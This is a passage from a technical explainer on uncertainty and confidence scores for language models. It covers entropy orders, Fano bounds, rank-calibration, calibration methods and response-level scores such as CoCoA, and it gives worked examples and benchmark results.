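The five-way split is more uncertain than the two-way split at every order up to about 3.8 and less uncertain above that. The question with a million alternatives makes the same switch relative to the two-way split somewhere between orders 1 and 2. For the same probabilities, the choice of formula can therefore create or remove a divergence between uncertainty and confidence, so a paper that reports such a divergence may not have found anything about how a model handles uncertainty.

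Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, measured the same effect in generated text. The study fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own output for nine rounds, repeated this with training text sampled at different temperatures, and compared word frequencies before and after. At training temperatures of 0.95 and 0.98, min-entropy rose, meaning that the most common word became less dominant, but Shannon entropy fell. At a temperature of 1, a 13,000-word text contained 24% fewer distinct words than before, while collision entropy was 0.91 bits higher. These distributions cover the words in a text, not the answers to a question, but the arithmetic is the same, and they show that these measures can move in opposite directions without contrived probabilities.

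A principled way to choose between the formulas is to decide how prediction errors should be penalized. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) applies this approach to language models. Suppose a forecaster knows the output distribution and must predict the next sample. If the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to that sample, the lowest achievable average penalty is the Shannon entropy. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, the lowest average penalty is 1 − p, which ranks questions exactly as min-entropy does. Chow's rule uses the second kind of penalty, so under its assumptions min-entropy is the better guide to whether to accept the top answer.

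### Free text and very large numbers of answers

The number of possible answers, M, enters Fano's inequality through log₂(M − 1), which grows slowly but without limit. In free text, M is very large. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different answers of 20 tokens, and log₂ of that number is about 332. If the top answer has a probability of 0.9, the entropy can be at most 0.75 bits with eight possible answers, 2.46 bits with a million, and 33.7 bits with 10¹⁰⁰. If the entropy is 1 bit, the top answer's probability can be at most 0.86 with eight possible answers, 0.96 with a million, and 0.997 with 10¹⁰⁰.

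With no limit on the number of answers, the upper bound on entropy disappears. *Fano-Type Inequalities Based on General Conditional Information Measures over Countably Infinite Alphabets* (Sakai, 2018) points to cases in which the error probability shrinks to zero while the entropy remains infinite. In a finite example, the top answer has probability 1 − 1/k, and the remaining 1/k is spread evenly over 2^(k²) other answers. As k grows, the top answer's probability approaches 1, but the other answers contribute at least (1/k) × k² = k bits, so the entropy also grows.

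The lower bound still holds because it does not depend on M. Ho and Verdú (2010) extended it to infinitely many answers in *On the interplay between conditional entropy and error probability*. It implies that 1 − p is at most half the entropy in bits, so an entropy of 0.2 bits guarantees a top probability of at least 0.9, however many responses are possible. Huang and colleagues were therefore right that low entropy requires a dominant answer.

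High entropy says much less. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (2026) rearranges Fano's inequality into a simpler, slightly weaker form for three or more answers:

1 − p ≥ (H − 1) / log₂(M − 1).

With eight answers, an entropy of 2.5 bits implies an error probability of at least 1.5/2.81, or 0.53. With 10¹⁰⁰ possible responses, even 10 bits implies only 9/332, or 0.03. The top response could then have a probability as high as about 0.97, or as low as about 0.001 if 1,024 responses are equally likely. No real model reaches the upper limit, because none spreads its leftover probability evenly over every string of 20 tokens. But free text normally has a long tail of individually improbable responses, partly because a model can word the same answer in many ways, and this tail raises Shannon entropy without making the top response less probable.

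Rényi entropies of order above 1 do not have this weakness. The sum Σ pᵢ^α is at least as large as its biggest term, p^α, and it follows that

H_∞ ≤ H_α ≤ (α/(α − 1)) × H_∞.

The entropy of order 2 is at most twice the min-entropy, and the entropy of order 4 is at most a third larger than the min-entropy, whatever the number of responses. In the table above, a million alternatives raise the Shannon entropy to 2.46 bits but leave the collision entropy (order 2) at 0.30 bits. A model's vocabulary is very large and most of its tokens are improbable, so *Beyond Entropy* (2026) prefers order 2 to Shannon entropy for next-token distributions. Sason and Verdú's results show that if responses grow longer and the error probability shrinks to zero, every entropy of order above 1 shrinks to zero too. For Shannon entropy, which has order 1, only the entropy per token has to shrink to zero, and for orders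 below 1 even the entropy per token may not.

Free text also makes the scores harder to estimate. Ten samples contain at most ten different responses, so the entropy computed from their counts cannot exceed log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, even if the true value is 30 bits. The largest share among the samples is biased upward, because random variation usually puts one answer ahead even when the answers are equally likely. With two equally likely answers, the more frequent one gets an average share of 0.62 in ten samples instead of 0.5. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* therefore checks the error rate estimated from the largest share against a second estimate based on entropy.

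Whether Shannon entropy or min-entropy is easier to estimate depends on access to the model. *Tight Sample Bounds for Rényi and Min-Entropy Estimation* (2026) reports that, from counts alone, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows in proportion to k/log k for Shannon entropy over k possible answers, but k log k for min-entropy. With token probabilities, min-entropy is easier to estimate. Aichberger and colleagues approximate it by generating a single response, taking the most probable token at each step, and adding up the negative log-probabilities. In simulations small enough to calculate the true values, this was usually accurate, while entropy estimates from several samples still varied widely. The method can fail because the most probable response may not start with the most probable first token. If "A" has a probability of 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely endings, while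 "B" has a probability of 0.4 and leads to only one, the method returns a response with a probability of 0.06 and misses the one with a probability of 0.4.

Aichberger and colleagues tested the single-response score on trivia, web-search and arithmetic questions with six 2024 models from the Llama 3.1 and Falcon Mamba families. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers averaged 0.721, compared with 0.677 for Shannon entropy from ten samples and 0.707 for the best version of semantic entropy. The single-response score ranked first in 13 of 18 combinations of model, answer length and method of judging correctness. The experiment does not establish that min-entropy is the better measure in principle, because it compared a precise estimate of min-entropy with noisy estimates of the other measures.

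A later experiment with less noisy entropies favored low orders instead. Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026), in *Free Lunch Uncertainty*, generated 32 solutions in parallel for each mathematics problem and added up Rényi entropies of the next-token distributions along the way. The sums only loosely approximate the entropy of the whole output distribution, since the sampler favors high-probability solutions. With four models from 2024 on MATH500, a set of competition problems, order 4 predicted correct answers almost exactly as well as the log-probability of the returned solution did, as the bound for orders above 1 would suggest. Their AUROCs were within 0.008 for every model. Order 1/2, which gives improbable alternatives much more weight, had an AUROC 0.022 to 0.044 higher than the log-probability's. Part of this advantage could come from length, because longer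 solutions accumulate more entropy and are more often wrong, but the margin remained among solutions of similar length. On these problems, the spread among the less likely continuations provided information about errors that the probability of the returned solution did not.

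## Converting an uncertainty score into a confidence score

An entropy of 2.3 bits and a confidence of 0.7 are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. The maximum entropy depends on the number of possible answers, so 2.3 bits is high with eight answers but low with a million. Other uncertainty scores have different ranges. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports semantic entropies above 100 for GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, while a score based on sample agreement cannot exceed 1.

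Subtracting an entropy of 2.3 from 1 gives −1.3, which cannot be a probability. Dividing the entropy by its maximum first keeps the result between 0 and 1 but does not make it a probability of being correct. If a model splits evenly between two of eight possible answers, the entropy is 1 bit out of a possible 3, and the subtraction gives 0.67, although neither answer has a probability above 0.5. For the bridge question, subtracting the uncertainty score of 0.46 from sample agreement from 1 gives 0.54. This is the chance that two random draws from the ten samples agree, which does not depend on whether the bridge opened in 1931.

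Researchers still use 1 − U when they need a number to compare with accuracy. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) computes the calibration error of 80 models this way. The subtraction is reasonable if U is an estimated probability of error. The simplest baseline in Vashurin and colleagues' benchmark defines U as 1 minus the sequence probability, so 1 − U is the probability that the model generates the response, not the probability that the response is correct.

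Vashurin and colleagues also test two ways of converting any uncertainty score to a value from 0 to 1. Linear scaling stretches or shrinks the scores to fit that range, and quantile scaling replaces each score with its rank. Neither method uses information about which answers were correct. Quantile-scaled confidence averages about 0.5 even if the model answers 90% of questions correctly.

The choice of scale can change which of two scores looks better. On one dataset in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), perplexity separated right from wrong answers slightly better than sequence probability (AUROC 0.710 against 0.676), but its calibration error was much worse (0.739 against 0.524).

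### Testing the order instead of the values

Huang and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by asking only whether answers get worse, on average, as uncertainty rises. They call this property rank-calibration. Let r(u) be the average correctness of all responses whose uncertainty is u. Correctness can be 1 or 0, or a grade in between, such as word overlap with a reference answer. Ideally r(u) falls as u rises, so that a response among the 10% with the lowest uncertainty also belongs to the 10% with the highest expected correctness. The rank-calibration error (RCE) measures the departure from this ideal:

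RCE = average over U of |P(r(U′) ≥ r(U)) − P(U′ ≤ U)|.

Here U is the uncertainty of one randomly chosen response and U′ that of another. The first probability is the share of responses whose expected correctness is at least as high as the chosen one's, and the second, P(U′ ≤ U), is the share that are no more uncertain. If expected correctness always falls as uncertainty rises, the two shares are always equal and the RCE is 0. For a confidence score, the share of responses with at least as much confidence replaces P(U′ ≤ U).

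Nobody knows r(u) exactly, so Huang and colleagues estimate it. They sort the responses by uncertainty, divide them into bins of equal size, and compute the average uncertainty and average correctness in each bin. They then compare each bin with all the others. For example, if 80 responses fall into four bins of 20, they compare each bin with the other three.

| Bin | Average entropy (bits) | Share correct | Share of other bins with no more entropy | Share of other bins at least as accurate | Gap |
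|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.70 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average gap is 1/6, so the estimated RCE is about 0.17. The error comes entirely from bins 2 and 3, which are in the wrong order. The estimate would be the same if bin 3 had an accuracy of 0.61, because RCE doesn't depend on the size of an inversion. The inversion may also be due to chance, since with only 20 responses per bin, the difference of 0.10 in accuracy has a standard error of 0.15.

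High values of the RCE are hard to interpret. A continuous score has a true RCE of 0.5 both when it is unrelated to correctness and when its relationship to correctness is exactly reversed. In practice, the estimate for an unrelated score is lower, because chance differences put the bins in a random order. With the 20 bins Huang and colleagues use, it averages 0.35. They acknowledge that nobody has thoroughly analysed the statistical behaviour of their estimate.

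### When a decreasing function is enough

For responses that are either right or wrong, Huang and colleagues prove that a strictly decreasing function can turn an uncertainty score into a calibrated confidence score if and only if the uncertainty score is rank-calibrated.

The proof uses r itself as the function. If the RCE is 0, r is strictly decreasing, so the responses that receive confidence r(u) are exactly those with uncertainty u. Their average correctness is r(u), and because correctness is scored as 1 or 0, this average is the share of them that are correct. A response with confidence r(u) is therefore correct with probability r(u), which is what calibration means. Any other strictly decreasing function would give at least some of these groups of responses a different confidence without changing their accuracy, so it would not be calibrated.

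Conversely, suppose C is a calibrated confidence score and U is any strictly decreasing function of C. A response with lower U has higher C and, because C is calibrated, is more likely to be correct, so U is rank-calibrated.

If the accuracy in bin 3 of the example had been 0.50, accuracy would have fallen from bin to bin, and a simple table could have converted entropy to confidence, with 0.3 bits becoming 0.85, 0.9 becoming 0.60, 1.6 becoming 0.50 and 2.3 becoming 0.30. The table would apply only to this model on these questions. A test that also included questions with many right answers would need a different table, since a model can spread its probability over several right answers.

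The theorem concerns scores with no rank-calibration error (RCE). For other scores, Huang and colleagues show that, given any two values above 0 and up to 0.5, some confidence score has one as its RCE and the other as its expected calibration error (ECE), so within that range the size of one error doesn't limit the size of the other. Their construction gives every response the same chance of being correct. Suppose that chance is 0.7 and the score is a random number between 0.69 and 0.71. The ECE is only 0.005, because every score is close to 0.7, but the order of the scores is meaningless and the RCE is 0.5. Conversely, dividing a calibrated score by ten preserves the order, so the RCE stays at 0, but if the score averaged 0.7 before, it now averages 0.07 and the ECE is 0.63.

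A simulation by Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, shows that a badly calibrated score can rank answers better than a well-calibrated one. They drew a random difficulty for each of 100,000 questions and simulated ten answers to each, making wrong answers more likely for harder questions. A score randomly set to 0 or 1, with 1 more likely for easier questions, had an ECE of 0.33 but an AUROC of 0.67. A constant score has an AUROC of 0.5 even when perfectly calibrated.

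A useless score can also be rank-calibrated. A constant score has a true RCE of 0 because it never ranks one response above another. The RCE estimated from bins would still be about 0.5, because the bins have equal uncertainty but differ in accuracy by chance.

### Two rank-calibrated scores can disagree

Two scores can both predict errors without being opposites, as in the earlier example with four responses. The same is true of rank-calibrated scores. Suppose each score has two levels and the four combinations are equally common.

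| | High confidence | Low confidence | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| High uncertainty | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Average accuracy | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Accuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.45 as uncertainty rises, and it rises from 0.40 to 0.80 as confidence rises, so both scores are rank-calibrated. But they conflict in half the cases, where uncertainty and confidence are both low or both high. The two scores are statistically independent.

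The scores can even rise together. If the two conflicting combinations each make up 35% of cases and the other two 15% each, accuracy falls from 0.69 at low uncertainty to 0.55 at high uncertainty, and rises from 0.48 at low confidence to 0.76 at high confidence. Both scores still pass the test, but their correlation is +0.4. The weakest form of the convention, that confidence tends to be lower where uncertainty is higher, therefore also fails.

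Calibrating the scores does not make them agree. When the cases are equally common, the theorem's conversion turns low uncertainty into a confidence of 0.75 and high uncertainty into 0.45. A response with low uncertainty and low confidence then gets a calibrated score of 0.75 from its uncertainty and 0.40 from its confidence, although such responses are right 60% of the time. Both scores still meet the definition of calibration, because each is an average over a different group of responses.

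Using both scores can lead to better decisions than using either alone. Suppose a system follows Chow's rule with a penalty of 10 for an error and 5 for a referral, so it should answer when the probability of being right is at least 0.5. If it uses only uncertainty, it answers the low-uncertainty cases, and the average penalty is 3.75 per question. If it uses only confidence, the average is 3.50. With both, it refers only the cases with an accuracy of 0.2, and the average falls to 3.25.

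Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, propose a stricter requirement that would expose the conflict. A multicalibrated score must be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups of responses, not just on average. They form the groups by clustering similar prompts and by asking the model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. If "high confidence" were one of the groups, the score of 0.75 for low uncertainty would fail, because accuracy there is 0.9.

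Only a direct comparison of the uncertainty and confidence scores can show whether they are opposites. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) compares them using their rank correlation, and treats this comparison as separate from ranking and calibration.

The conflict also occurs with real answers. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which female artist had hits with "Feel Like Making Love" and "The First Time Ever I Saw Your Face", and it correctly answered Roberta Flack. Semantic entropy was higher for this question than for about 86% of the others, but the response's negative log-likelihood (minus the logarithm of its sequence probability) was higher than that of only about 5% of the other responses. Both scores had a low RCE on the full set of trivia questions (0.059 for semantic entropy and 0.038 for negative log-likelihood).

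### Results for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5

Huang and colleagues applied their test to two versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, and to GPT-3.5. The questions included 11,322 from TriviaQA, 3,600 from Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, and 10,570 from SQuAD, where the prompt includes a passage containing the answer. They resampled each dataset 20 times and averaged the results. They used graded correctness mainly because, with the usual cut-off between right and wrong, the choice of cut-off can change which score performs best. With GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, negative log-likelihood had a lower AUROC than the other scores when the cut-off was below 0.2 and the highest when it was above 0.8.

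*Assessing Monotone Dependence* (Walz, Eberl and Gneiting, 2025) reanalysed the same data with a different statistic, the coefficient of monotone association (CMA). When answers are graded right or wrong, CMA equals AUROC. When grades are continuous, it is an average of the AUROCs at every possible cut-off, with the most weight on cut-offs near the middle of the ranking. A CMA of 0.5 means the score is no better than chance. The table shows RCE (lower is better) and CMA (higher is better), with correctness measured by ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score.

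| Model and questions | RCE, negative log-likelihood | RCE, semantic entropy | CMA, negative log-likelihood | CMA, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat, SQuAD | 0.052 | 0.127 | 0.559 | 0.513 |
| Llama-2-chat, Natural Questions | 0.167 | 0.060 | 0.554 | 0.680 |
| Llama-2-chat, TriviaQA | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.750 | 0.777 |
| GPT-3.5, SQuAD | 0.037 | 0.100 | 0.650 | 0.640 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.739 | 0.752 |
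| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.783 | 0.791 |

For Llama-2-chat, negative log-likelihood does better than semantic entropy on SQuAD but worse on Natural Questions. Both statistics show this reversal, and the RCE shows it with all four measures of correctness and at both temperatures that Huang and colleagues tried. Negative log-likelihood is a measure of confidence in the response with its direction reversed, while semantic entropy measures uncertainty about the question, so neither kind of measure was better in general, even for one model.

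On TriviaQA, the best measure depends on which statistic is used, and the SQuAD results suggest why. On SQuAD, the RCE of 0.052 for Llama-2-chat's negative log-likelihood looks excellent, but the CMA of 0.559 is barely above chance. RCE reflects only whether average correctness falls in order from bin to bin, and that order can be nearly perfect while good and bad answers remain thoroughly mixed within each bin. AUROC or CMA is therefore also needed to judge how much a score helps in sorting answers.

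The SQuAD results also depend on how one measures correctness. Walz and colleagues computed 40 CMA values for the two Llama models on this dataset, and 23 were below 0.5, meaning that more uncertain answers tended to receive better grades. For Llama 2 without chat training, negative log-likelihood had a CMA of 0.605 when a language model compared the answer's meaning with the reference, but 0.411 with METEOR, a measure based largely on matching words. Walz and colleagues suggest that reading-comprehension questions create uncertainty about the exact form of the response as well as the facts. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, all 120 values were above 0.5.

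### Repairing the order

A strictly monotone function cannot fix a score with a high RCE, because it keeps the responses in the same order. It can only correct the scale, which is often the larger problem for stated confidence. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses isotonic regression, which fits the best monotone function to the data. This cut the ECE from 0.322 to 0.038 on one dataset, but raised it from 0.005 to 0.026 on another, where the error was already low.

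To change the order, Huang and colleagues use histogram binning. They split the data in half, divide the range of uncertainty into bins, and compute the average correctness of each bin on one half. Each response in the other half then receives its bin's average as its confidence score. In the four-bin example, responses with 0.9 bits of entropy would receive a confidence of 0.60, and those with 1.6 bits would receive 0.70. The method corrects the order of these two bins by dropping the convention that higher uncertainty means lower confidence.

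With GPT-3.5 and ROUGE-L, binning reduced the RCE of semantic entropy from 0.100 to 0.037 on SQuAD, from 0.052 to 0.030 on Natural Questions and from 0.059 to 0.026 on TriviaQA. The procedure needs graded answers from the same benchmark. Huang and colleagues leave extending it to other questions for future work.

Vashurin and colleagues regard the same reordering as a defect because it can change the quality of a score substantially and unpredictably. They prefer a variant of isotonic regression that preserves the order. Binning corrects the score's ranking if responses with 1.6 bits of entropy really are more accurate than those with 0.9, but with 20 responses in each bin, the observed difference may well be noise.

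Huang and colleagues list isotonic regression among the methods that cannot improve rank-calibration, but this is true only if it keeps all the distinctions in the original score. Ordinary isotonic regression merges neighbouring groups that are in the wrong order. It would give bins 2 and 3 both a confidence of 0.65, leaving three levels with accuracies of 0.85, 0.65 and 0.30 and no inversion. Walz and colleagues also note that such merging can raise the AUROC. The improvement comes from no longer ranking one of the two groups above the other.

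### Newer models

In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) compared ways of converting uncertainty scores into confidence scores on more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used ECE and AUROC, not the RCE. Their six main tasks, such as multiplying matrices and predicting a program's output, have long answers that a computer can check piece by piece, so grading errors don't affect the results.

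Binning gave the lowest ECE but made the ranking worse. Some of this loss is unavoidable because all responses in a bin receive the same score, which erases their order. Amit and colleagues report each metric under the conversion that works best for it, so their ECE and AUROC figures can describe different versions of a score. A user who has to choose one conversion may not achieve both figures.

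In the same experiments, reasoning before answering improved calibration but worsened ranking. Models that reasoned had a 78% higher share of correct pieces, a 61% better ECE and a 23% lower AUROC, in relative terms, than otherwise identical models that didn't. For the models trained to reason, the gain in accuracy statistically explained the gain in calibration. Higher accuracy can improve calibration without improving ranking. For example, if a model gives everything a confidence of about 0.95 and its accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.9, its ECE falls from about 0.45 to 0.05, even though its scores are no better at identifying the remaining errors.

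## One score for the question, another for each response

An uncertainty score U(x) has one value per question, while a confidence score C(x, y) has one for each response. The two can therefore conflict, as the normal-distribution example from Lin and colleagues shows. Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's high temperature in two towns. Both forecasts have a mean of 20 °C, but the standard deviation is 2 degrees in the first town and 5 in the second, so uncertainty, measured as variance, is 4 and 25. Confidence in a response is the negative of its distance from the mean in standard deviations. For a high of 24 °C, confidence is −2 in the first town and −0.8 in the second, so it is higher where the forecast is more uncertain. The probability density at 24 °C is also about twice as high in the second town, so dividing by the standard deviation is not the cause of the conflict.

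Dividing by the standard deviation hides a link between the two scores. The average of this confidence over values drawn from the forecast is about −0.80 in both towns, and would be for any standard deviation. But the average squared distance from the mean is the variance, which is 4 in the first town and 25 in the second. If squared distance measures lack of confidence in a value, and variance measures uncertainty, then uncertainty is the average lack of confidence. Some common scores for language models are related in the same way.

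### Uncertainty as an average over responses

Entropy is the average of −log₂ P(y | x), which measures lack of confidence in one response. The same holds for sample agreement. With m samples and similarity s, Lin and colleagues' confidence score for response yᵢ is

C(x, yᵢ) = (1/m) Σⱼ s(yᵢ, yⱼ).

Their uncertainty score is 1 minus the average similarity over all m² pairs. Averaging over pairs is the same as averaging C over the responses, so

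U(x) = 1 − (1/m) Σᵢ C(x, yᵢ).

The ten samples for the bridge question give the following values.

| Answer | Samples | −log₂ P | Entropy | Agreement, C | Uncertainty, U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 7 | 0.51 | 1.16 | 0.7 | 0.46 |
| 1934 | 2 | 2.32 | 1.16 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| 1887 | 1 | 3.32 | 1.16 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Average over the ten samples | | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

If a researcher pools all the sampled responses to many questions, average confidence at each level of U is exactly 1 − U, so the convention always holds on average for this pair of scores. The correlation between U and C is minus the standard deviation of U divided by that of C. For example, if the pool contains the bridge question and another question on which all ten samples agree, the correlation is −0.80. The correlation moves toward zero as responses to the same question differ more in confidence.

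However, a user sees only one response, and the identity does not constrain that response. If the model answers by sampling, about one user in ten is told 1887, which has a confidence of 0.1, while the uncertainty is 0.46 for every user. If another question's samples split 5–5 between two answers, U is 0.5 and C is 0.5 for both answers. A user who is told 1934 therefore gets an answer with less uncertainty (0.46) but also less confidence (0.2) than either of those. Such conflicts can also occur when the model always shows the most common answer. The 6–1–1–1–1 split from earlier has a U of 0.6 and a top C of 0.6, both higher than for the 5–5 split.

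### What response-level scores add

Lin and colleagues treat the samples as a graph. Each response is a node, and the similarity between two responses is the weight of their connection. A node's degree is the total weight of its connections, so the agreement score above is the degree divided by m. Lin and colleagues derive two more measures from the same graph.

One of these is a continuous version of the number of distinct meanings. Let W be the matrix of similarities and D the diagonal matrix of degrees. The normalised graph Laplacian is L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), and if its eigenvalues are λ₁ to λ_m, the score is

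U = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ).

When the samples form groups with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between groups, the sum equals the number of groups, which is three for the bridge question. Partial similarity gives values in between. For example, two responses with similarity a have a score of 2/(1 + a), which is 2 if they are unrelated, 1.33 if a is 0.5 and 1 if they are equivalent. This measure gives a score for the question, not for each response.

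The other measure, eccentricity, gives both an uncertainty score for the question and a confidence score for each response. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give each response a position in space, and a response's confidence is minus its distance from the centre of all the positions. For the bridge question, with three eigenvectors, the distances are 0.21 for 1931, 0.63 for 1934 and 0.95 for 1887. Uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared distances over all ten samples, which is 1.41 here. This measure also combines the response-level values, but not as a plain average.

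Lin and colleagues tested the measures on 9,960 questions from TriviaQA, 3,610 from Natural Questions and 7,983 from CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages. They drew 20 responses per question from each of four models released in 2022 or 2023: OPT, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5. They evaluated question-level scores on how well they predicted the share of the 20 responses that were right, and response-level scores on how well they predicted whether each response was right. They reported the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, as a percentage, in a separate table for each target.

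The best possible performance differs between the two targets. An ideal question-level score discards the questions with the lowest accuracy first, but it has to treat right and wrong responses to the same question alike. An ideal response-level score discards every wrong response before any right one. This difference in performance is the most that response-level information could add to a perfect question-level score.

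| Questions and model | Random order | Ideal order of questions | Ideal order of responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, LLaMA | 23.63 | 47.67 | 57.69 | 10.02 |
| Natural Questions, OPT | 8.60 | 23.28 | 29.65 | 6.37 |
| TriviaQA, OPT | 25.75 | 54.72 | 60.68 | 5.96 |
| Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 | 62.72 | 90.65 | 91.97 | 1.32 |
| CoQA, LLaMA 2 | 78.71 | 96.92 | 97.55 | 0.63 |
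| TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 | 87.42 | 99.09 | 99.17 | 0.08 |

The difference is large when a model often gives both correct and incorrect responses to the same question. It nearly disappears when, for most questions, the responses are either all correct or all incorrect.

Actual scores can still be compared across the two targets. A question-level score gives a question the same place in the discard order whichever of the 20 responses the user sees, so its area is the same on both targets. Semantic entropy, for example, has identical figures in both tables. Any change in a measure's area therefore comes from replacing its question-level version with its response-level version.

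Lin and colleagues report that agreement and eccentricity typically improved after this replacement. LLaMA 2 on CoQA was an exception, with agreement falling from 90.18 to 89.75 and eccentricity rising only from 90.02 to 90.21. Standard deviations were about 0.2 over ten repetitions. The eigenvalue score, which is the same for every response to a question, also reached 90.21. One possible reason, based on the table of ceilings, is that even perfect knowledge of which responses were right would have added only 0.63 points to a perfect question-level score.

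The results for P(True) are consistent with this explanation. Lin and colleagues averaged P(True) over the 20 responses to get a question-level score. Using each response's own value instead raised the area in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain, from 24.72 to 27.62, was for LLaMA on Natural Questions, where the difference between the ceilings is 10 points. For LLaMA 2 on CoQA, the area fell from 79.92 to 79.55. However, P(True) was a weak score for these models. For OPT on TriviaQA, both versions did worse than a random order.

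### The risk of giving a particular response

Lin and colleagues suggested that methods using both uncertainty and confidence might predict the quality of responses better than either alone. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine two scores, but both describe the response that the user sees. They start from minimum Bayes risk decoding, a technique from machine translation. It picks the response with the lowest expected loss, treating the model's own output distribution as the distribution of correct answers. The risk of a response y is

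R(y | x) = average of loss(y, y′) over responses y′ drawn from the model.

If the loss is 0 when y′ is identical to y and 1 otherwise, the risk is 1 − P(y | x). If the loss is 1 minus the similarity of y and y′, the risk is the response's average disagreement with the samples. Sequence probability and sample agreement are therefore both expected losses, under different definitions of error. For the bridge question, both risks are 0.3 for 1931, 0.8 for 1934 and 0.9 for 1887. The question-level uncertainty of 0.46 is the risk of giving a randomly sampled answer, and the lowest risk is 0.3, from answering 1931.

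CoCoA multiplies a measure of the response's improbability by its disagreement with the samples. With sequence probability, the score is

−log P(y | x) × average of (1 − s(y, y′)).

Suppose two responses each have a probability of 0.2, but one agrees with 70% of the samples and the other with only 20%. Using base-2 logarithms, their scores are 2.32 × 0.3 = 0.70 and 2.32 × 0.8 = 1.86. Sequence probability alone would give both responses the same score. The product is another reversed confidence score, although Vashurin and colleagues call it an uncertainty score.

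The product follows from choosing a loss of −log P(y | x) × (1 − s(y, y′)), because the first factor does not depend on y′ and can be taken outside the average. This shows that the product can be read as an expected loss, but it does not justify choosing that loss. A wrong answer normally does a user no more harm when the model gave it a low probability. The case for the product therefore rests on the experiments.

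Vashurin and colleagues used three small models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B) on four question-answering datasets, two translation datasets and one summarisation dataset. They computed the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) up to 50% rejection. The next table shows averages for Llama's greedy responses, which it produces by taking the most probable token at each step.

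| Score | Belongs to | Questions | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Question | 0.310 | 0.323 | 0.033 |
| Semantic entropy | Question | 0.356 | 0.343 | 0.033 |
| Agreement among all samples | Question | 0.406 | 0.302 | 0.081 |
| Agreement with the response given | Response | 0.437 | 0.421 | 0.024 |
| Sequence probability | Response | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.328 |
| CoCoA with sequence probability | Response | 0.451 | 0.519 | 0.378 |

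CoCoA had the highest PRR in all three columns, and some version of it also came first on every task with the other two models. These are averages over datasets, with exceptions such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which sequence probability alone did better than the product for all three models (0.508 against 0.485 for Llama). When the response is a single letter, agreement among samples is largely a noisy estimate of the probability already known, so multiplying by it mostly adds noise.

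Replacing the response's own disagreement with the average disagreement among all samples allows a more direct comparison of question-level and response-level scores. The resulting variant combines confidence in a response with uncertainty about the question, as Lin and colleagues had suggested. For greedy responses, it had a lower PRR than the original in 18 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, but by at most 0.032. The three exceptions were all on MMLU. A greedy response usually resembles most of the samples, so its own disagreement and the average disagreement carry much the same information.

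The advantage grew when the system drew several samples and returned the most probable one. On translation, it was 0.03 to 0.17, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for greedy responses. For greedy responses, sequence probability had a higher PRR than semantic entropy in all nine combinations of model and task. When the response was the most probable sample, semantic entropy had the higher PRR in seven of the nine, although by only 0.001 in one. The largest reversal for Mistral was on translation, where semantic entropy had a PRR of 0.438, ordinary entropy 0.406 and sequence probability 0.252.

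Perplexity, which also describes a single response but corrects for length, had a PRR of 0.686 on the same translations, so this reversal does not show that uncertainty about the question is the better guide. The likely problem is that picking the output with the highest sequence probability favours short outputs, including incomplete ones, and the same measure then scores them well because they are short. The order of the three scores was the same when Vashurin and colleagues graded the translations with a second quality measure. The grading mattered much more on mathematics problems, where perplexity had a PRR of 1.000 for Falcon's most probable samples with the standard accuracy measure but 0.156 when GPT-4o graded the answers.

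Vashurin and colleagues also tried adding the two factors instead of multiplying them, which usually worked less well. The negative logarithm of a long response's probability can be very large, while disagreement cannot exceed 1, so the sum ranks responses almost the same way sequence probability does. For Llama on German–English translation, the sum had a PRR of 0.462, compared with 0.456 for sequence probability alone and 0.582 for the product. BSDetector, the earlier additive method from Chen and Mueller, avoids this problem because both its terms lie between 0 and 1.

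*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) describes CoCoA as improving both calibration and discrimination. The PRR results support only the claim about discrimination, because PRR does not measure calibration.

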